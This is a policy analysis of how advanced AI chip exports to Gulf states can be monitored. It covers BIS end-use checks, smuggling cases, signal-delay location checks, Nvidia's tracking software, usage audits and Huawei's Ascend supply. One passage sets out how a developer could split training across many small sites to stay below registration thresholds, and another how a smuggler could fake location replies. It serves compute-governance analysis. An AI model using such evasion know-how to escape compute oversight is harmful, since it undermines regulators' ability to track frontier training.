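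Small clusters are harder to find. The November 2026 American rule starts to apply at 750 H100s, which need about one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The UAE is considering large underground halls, but these would be easier to find than a cluster that small, since they still need power lines and somewhere to release their heat.

### Inspections by export control officers

To find out whether exported goods are where they should be, BIS sends someone to look. Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how these "end-use checks" work:

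1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a visit with the American embassy's help.
3. An export control officer visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the rules, and an "unfavorable" one means there are signs of a violation. If the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company restricted access, the rating is "unverified". An unfavorable or unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list.

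The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025, which works out to about 135 checks per officer per year.

According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 and was asking Congress to fund 65. It also wanted to expand its whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

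A second audit suggests that BIS also manages its checks badly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. In 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports for a check, or about one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it selected over five years, it never carried out 23 and left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors and accepted their recommendations for closer supervision.

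The Gulf should be easier to monitor than China. Most of its advanced chips will go to a few large sites, and BIS already has an officer in the UAE. But one officer can't check 100,000 chips individually, and the servers an official sees may not be the ones the official came to check.

Smugglers have already exploited this. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China through Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, one of them, Ting-Wei Sun, helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

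### How many chips have gone missing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity and more than twice what the first phase of Stargate UAE is expected to have. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling and is much less certain.

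Trade records provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). The Super Micro case and the trade gap both point to Southeast Asia as the main smuggling route. This is only weak evidence that less smuggling goes through the Gulf, because investigators find more smuggling where they look harder.

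### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. This requires "landmark" servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. Modern GPUs can identify themselves cryptographically, and no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply to a landmark server shows that the chip is near it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s.

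Suppose a landmark server in Abu Dhabi checks a chip that should be in the same city:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The reply arrives after 6 milliseconds.
4. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal had to go both ways. The chip is therefore at most 6 × 300 ÷ 2 = 900 km away.
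5. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond, so the realistic limit is 600 km.

China's western border is roughly 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, and a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds. The chip in the example therefore cannot be in China, but it could be in Iran, whose coast is about 250 km away. Ruling out Iran would require a reply in under 1.7 milliseconds, which is possible only if the landmark server is very close to the chip and the network is fast.

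A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler's best option would be to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine in Abu Dhabi answer for it. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a busy network also causes delays. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that location features would produce many false positives, each of which BIS would have to investigate. Dunlap thought paperwork and end-use checks were more realistic. But in the Super Micro case, an inspector mistook the dummy servers for real ones, and the dummies could not have answered a signed challenge.

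### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

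On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, this was the last approval the bill needed from congressional leaders. The bill had not become law by December 5, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If Commerce accepted inventory monitoring alone, the law might require little more than record-keeping. The 2025 text also applied only to chips a company was about to export or transfer, so it would not have covered chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

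Nvidia acted first, saying on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is at most a few percent of the world's AI chips. The software estimates a GPU's location from server data and signal delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

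The requirement would probably cover Core42 and Humain, but apparently not Oracle at Stargate UAE, since Oracle is American. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could stop selling to them, but it would lose revenue.

Nvidia used to resist such measures. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). This argument is good against a remote off switch but weaker against location checks, which only need the chip to identify itself. Foreign buyers might still fear that location checks will lead to off switches. Rahman describes a proposal for chips that stop working unless the authorities renew their licence.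 Current chips can't do this, but a buyer planning a campus for the 2030s may want a promise that later chips won't be able to either.

Privacy depends on what the software collects. A delay check needs only a chip's identity and how long it takes to reply, while broader data from the servers could show how heavily a customer uses its machines. A Gulf government might object even to the delay check if it revealed where the military keeps its servers.

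Resellers worry about sales. Richard Rudometkin, of the American reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Industry groups had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires tracking of its own customers.

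### What the chips are being used for

Satellite images and location checks can't show whether a chip that is where it should be is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model for a foreign army. Power readings might help a little, since a long training run tends to draw steady power, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But an operator could hide this difference by running other work at quiet times.

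The operator's logs are much more useful. They can show which chips each account used, for how long, and how the chips communicated. If a log shows that one customer used 20,000 H100s for 30 days, an auditor can work out that the job took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, twice the EU's threshold. The auditor could check the log against the electricity meter, because 20,000 H100s need about 25 MW of IT power.

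Even an accurate log might not show what the work was for. Serving a popular model can take as many operations as training a new one, although heavy traffic between chips would suggest training. Learning what a model can do requires testing it, and the customer may refuse the necessary access.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centers receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send challenges to random chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. They would not see the content of the work. But most chips in a commercial data center are busy with legitimate work, so auditors would still need the operator's records to know which jobs were unreported.

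Inspectors on site could look for tampering, compare serial numbers with the records and question staff. The operator could look up a small tenant in a minute, but random inspections would be a poor way to find one. Soliman estimates half a million chips per gigawatt, so the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 1,400 racks of 72 chips. A Chinese company needs only four GB300 racks to exceed the American threshold. Inspectors would have to check more than half of the racks to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those four.

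Employees may be the best source if the operator is hiding something. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers to punish them, but that would do little to protect a technician in Abu Dhabi whose employer and residence permit were both Emirati.

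### Training spread over many small sites

All of this assumes that training needs a large cluster. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether a developer could avoid detection by using many small sites. With a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, rather than one, before combining its changes with those of the other sites. The sites also compress what they send, so a 100-megabit internet connection can be enough.

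Rahman imagines a developer who limits each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, just below the registration threshold in a proposed international treaty, and trains for up to two years. The model then estimates how much computing is wasted:

Useful computing = total computing × efficiency

Efficiency is the product of several penalties. The largest comes from combining copies of the model that have drifted apart, which in most of Rahman's scenarios leaves 15–90% of the computing useful. Infrequent exchanges reduce efficiency by another 2–10% and compression by about 1%. Splitting a single copy between sites, if necessary, reduces it further. Small sites have little memory, so the developer may also have to train a model that is too small for the amount of computing, which makes the result worse. Rahman accounts for this separately.

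| Training target | Sites | Hardware cost | Ideal single-cluster training of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, limit in the proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta's Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without using any site large enough to need registration. That seems right for the lower thresholds, but the table does not support Rahman's claim that the models could be as capable as today's frontier models. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the amount of compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

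The larger estimates are also uncertain. The biggest published DiLoCo-based run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than the last row, and Rahman's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months is not worth doing. Finishing in that time would take at least five times as much hardware.

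Rahman wants regulators to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit would cover sites with many older chips. For example, 50 of Nvidia's A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but three times the memory, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%.

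Nobody in the Gulf currently needs to do this. The 34 sites in the table have 544 chips in total, fewer than the 750 or so that a Chinese company can use in one data center without a licence. Above that limit, splitting the work would not remove the need for a licence, because the November rule adds up computing across linked data centers (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)).

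Linking large sites is more relevant to the Gulf. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov, who found that developers could feasibly train one model across 23 large data centers joined by 4,800 km of fibre. If the UAE replaces its campus with a network of data centers, it may therefore be better for training than the distances between its sites suggest. Satellites could still find most of the sites.

### What a Gulf host would have to permit

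A host can't easily stop satellites from photographing a building, but nearly every other check needs its consent.

| Check | What the host would have to permit |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing |
| Power readings | Its state utility sharing meter data |
| Location by signal delay | Trusted servers in or near the country, and replies from every chip |
| BIS inspections | Entry for American officers and access to the data halls |
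| Operators' logs | Disclosure of customers' records, possibly including ministries' |
| Short-notice inspections | Entry before the operator has time to prepare |

Gulf governments will probably accept location checks and scheduled visits, because they want more chips. If a company turned away a BIS officer, the officer would rate the check unverified, which could hold up the company's next shipment. Short-notice inspections are a bigger request. Rahman points out that the United States and Russia used to inspect each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, but Washington is unlikely to let Emirati inspectors into data centers in Texas. It would have to offer something else in return. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on inspections, which would work only while the host still wanted to buy them.

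Logs are the most valuable evidence and the hardest for a host to share. At Stargate UAE, the US government could ask OpenAI and Oracle for them, since those companies will presumably hold the records. At a site run by Core42 or Humain, the US government would have to rely on the host government or on terms attached to the chips. Neither Qatar nor the United States has said whether the security terms of their chip deal will let American officials see the logs.

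Military sites would be the hardest to check. The UAE's armed forces need no licence for advanced chips, and they are unlikely to let an American officer into an underground base to count the servers.

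## Clusters built on Chinese chips

Nearly all of these American controls and checks depend on Gulf clusters needing American chips. If a Saudi ministry filled a data hall with processors from the Chinese company Huawei, Washington could not block further deliveries, and the machines would not run Nvidia's tracking software. Large clusters still need American chips, because Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and most of that will stay in China. But a government that wants only a few thousand chips can probably get them from Huawei, and Malaysia may soon try to do so.

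### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even on the estimates most favorable to Huawei, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

In 2025 a senior Trump administration official said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. That figure left out a stockpile of 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, projected 805,000 chips, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. For 2026, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan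 for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 chips because the latest Ascends have two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is higher and matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. If the 800,000 figure is right, Huawei has even less to export.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the year's total will use a slower kind of memory. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of around 1 million H100s a year by 2028, hardly more than it makes now.

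The 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE equal 29% of Huawei's 2026 AI chip output. The full gigawatt should have about 2 million, because the later buildings will probably get newer chips. Huawei would need about 2.3 years to produce that much computing power at its 2026 rate. Humain's licence covers 35,000 Nvidia chips, which equal about 119,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of Huawei's 2026 output.

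### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the 950DT. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar.

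The two chips, however, offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This matters for running a finished model, because the speed of generating an answer often depends more on how fast the chip can read the weights than on how fast it can calculate. A ministry running a chatbot would therefore lose less by choosing Huawei than a company training a frontier model would.

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fast network links 72 in a rack. Each Huawei system would have about 4,100 H100-equivalents, so matching the first phase of Stargate UAE would take about 61. Distant chips share slower connections, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the system performs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*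 reports that such systems use a great deal of power. Cheap Gulf electricity would therefore benefit an Ascend cluster more than an Nvidia one.

### Which models companies have trained on them

Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, so large-scale training on them is possible. Other developers have had more trouble. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. The problem was at least partly Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

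In September 2026, leading Chinese developers still trained their models mostly on Nvidia chips and ran the finished models on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. This may be changing. In November, HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* said that DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and that Alibaba was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' news, and DeepSeek does not appear to have confirmed the story. If DeepSeek succeeds, Gulf developers will have much better evidence that they could train a strong model without Nvidia chips.

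### What is left for export

Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the company, said in September 2026 that it therefore had no plan for a full international expansion, though it supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60%.

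It has still looked for foreign customers, but no large sale seems to have followed.

| Customer | Date | Offer or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | By July 2025 | Older 910B chips, in the low thousands | No interest |
| Saudi Arabia | By July 2025 | Same | Talks reportedly advanced, no known sale |
| Thailand | By July 2025 | Same | Unclear |
| Private project in Malaysia | 2025 | About 3,000 Ascends | Huawei said it had shipped none |
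| Egyptian government | August 2026 | 2,008 Ascends | No decision known |
| Malaysian government | September 2026 | 910C chips, number unknown | No decision known |

Huawei also offered customers remote access to a large Ascend system in China. A Gulf customer that accepted could use the chips without importing them, much as Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but its data would be under Chinese jurisdiction.

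Huawei offered Egypt 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training and another 600 chips for running models, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The training cluster would be equivalent to about 700 H100s, so at 40% utilisation it would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US State Department nevertheless began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

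Two weeks later, Egypt announced an Nvidia-based data center that would start at 20 MW and eventually reach 200 MW. Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026) does not say whether the project replaced Huawei's bid. The builders are private companies, so the government could still buy Huawei's Ascend chips for its own data centers.

Malaysia may be Huawei's best chance of a sale abroad. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that the country was leaning towards the 910C for a RM2 billion ($494 million) project meant to increase its control over national data. Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. If half the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, Malaysia could buy about 12,000. That is less than 3% of the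 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the chip shortage would not stop the sale.

### Huawei's presence in the Gulf

Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, according to EnterpriseAM. It doesn't necessarily have Ascend chips there, since a cloud service can run without them. But Huawei could install Ascends in its own Saudi data centers and rent them out, without any Saudi company having to buy one. Because the operator would be Chinese, Beijing rather than Washington could order it to cut off a customer.

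G42 agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to get American chips. It is unclear whether Humain has made a similar promise. Humain's announced chip suppliers are all American, and Kahn lists the startup Groq among them. The unpublished conditions of Humain's American licence may restrict Chinese equipment. Other Saudi bodies may be freer to use Chinese chips, and the advanced talks reported in 2025 were with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency.

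### The American claim over Chinese chips

On May 13, 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies everywhere that using Ascend chips could break American law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies the foreign direct product rule to chips that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory may make:

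1. Designers of advanced Chinese chips probably use American software, and the factories probably use equipment based on American technology. The chips are then subject to the EAR.
2. Somebody therefore probably needed an American licence to send the design to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back. Huawei's involvement could require a licence too, because it is on the Entity List.
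3. If nobody obtained those licences, the chips are the product of a violation.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but says the list is not exhaustive. The newer 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest chip controls begin, so the same reasoning should apply to it. A buyer is supposed to ask its supplier for proof of the earlier licences. If there were none, the buyer needs permission from BIS to go ahead, according to Mondaq. BIS makes an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

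Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that the guidance itself gives companies the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires, since they can no longer say they had no reason to suspect a violation. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, compares this to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia illegally and warned companies not to service them. BIS identified those aircraft individually, but it presumes a violation for a whole class of chips.

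BIS officials have told industry groups that the prohibition also covers supplying parts for a server that contains an Ascend and updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because the supplier of a cable or a fan is arguably not using or servicing the chip. If BIS is right, a Gulf ministry with Ascends could have trouble getting American software and components for the rest of its data center.

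BIS has a strong factual case for the 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies in the chip. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The 950 relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and on Chinese memory, so BIS would have to base its claim mainly on design software and factory equipment. That claim will weaken if China replaces American tools with its own.

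#### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry replied on May 21, 2025 that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American restrictions could be breaking Chinese law, including its anti-foreign sanctions law (Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). By then BIS had removed from its press release the statement that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated American rules. The guidance itself stayed in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025), though Fortune (2025) describes the removal as a softening. The guidance still addresses companies in the United States and abroad, so the legal claim hardly changed.

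China showed a year later that it was willing to act on such threats. On May 2, 2026, it issued its first order forbidding companies in China to comply with particular American sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). That order concerned five oil refineries accused of trading with Iran and had nothing to do with chips. A Gulf company with no business in China has little to fear from a similar order on Ascends. Aramco, which owns 49% of Humain and has invested in Chinese refineries, would have to be more careful in explaining a refusal to buy from Huawei.

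#### Enforcement so far

BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip, even though hundreds of thousands are running in China. It has instead pursued companies that supplied Huawei and its manufacturers. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over shipments to SMIC, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). The Dutch site Tweakers, citing Reuters, reports that American officials also considered fining TSMC $1 billion or more over the dies that reached Huawei, but no outcome seems to be public.

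These companies have large businesses that depend on the United States. Most Ascend users are in China, where BIS cannot collect a fine. A purchase by Malaysia would be a harder case, because BIS would have to decide whether to punish a friendly government. It could do so without going to court by refusing licences for Nvidia chips, which Malaysia has needed since November 2026. BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews applications. But refusing the licences would give Malaysia another reason to buy from Huawei.

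### Does refusing American chips help Huawei?

Nvidia and other opponents of strict controls argue that countries that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei has too few chips to sell, so the United States loses little by refusing to sell its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that China's chip output was relatively small, but warned against taking "too much comfort" in that because of China's global ambitions.

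For gigawatt clusters, the figures clearly support defenders of the export controls. If Washington had refused chips for Stargate UAE, Huawei would have needed about 2.3 years of output at its 2026 rate to replace all 2 million H100-equivalents, and it would have had to divert those chips from Chinese customers, who already want more than it can make. G42 would most likely have built a much smaller cluster or waited.

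The shortage argument fails for clusters of a few thousand chips. Egypt's order would take about 0.1% of Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei could gain a government customer, experience abroad and a better chance at the next contract. American refusal does not explain Malaysia's interest in Huawei chips, because companies there could still buy Nvidia chips without a licence when the government was considering Huawei. Malaysia wanted control over its data, and fear of future American restrictions may have added to Huawei's appeal. The UAE, which had just been promised a large supply of Nvidia chips, showed no interest in Huawei's offer. That fits the view that access to American chips keeps buyers away from Huawei, but the UAE might have rejected a few thousand older chips anyway.

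Small offers can also help a buyer that never accepts them. The State Department put together its bid for Egypt after Huawei had made one. A Gulf government could likewise invite Huawei to bid, hoping to get better terms from Washington, though G42 has more to lose from this than a country without an American deal.

The best evidence that refusal helps Huawei comes from China. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero (Tom's Hardware). According to Epoch AI, this could improve Huawei's products because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in the software, and Huawei can then fix them and design better chips. Refusing chips to the Gulf would add little to this process, because Huawei already has more Chinese customers than it can serve.

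American policy towards China also affects how many Ascends are available to buyers outside China. The November 2026 limit on renting chips abroad pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei, which leaves fewer chips for export in the short term. Selling American chips to China has the opposite effect. The United States approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. If most were H200s, which compute as fast as H100s, their total computing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's whole output for 2026. Huang's remark suggests that few had arrived by then, but large deliveries would let Huawei export more Ascends.

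The shortage may not last. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for at least six clusters the size of Stargate UAE. Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's, but by then a Gulf state that could not get American chips might be able to build a large cluster without them.
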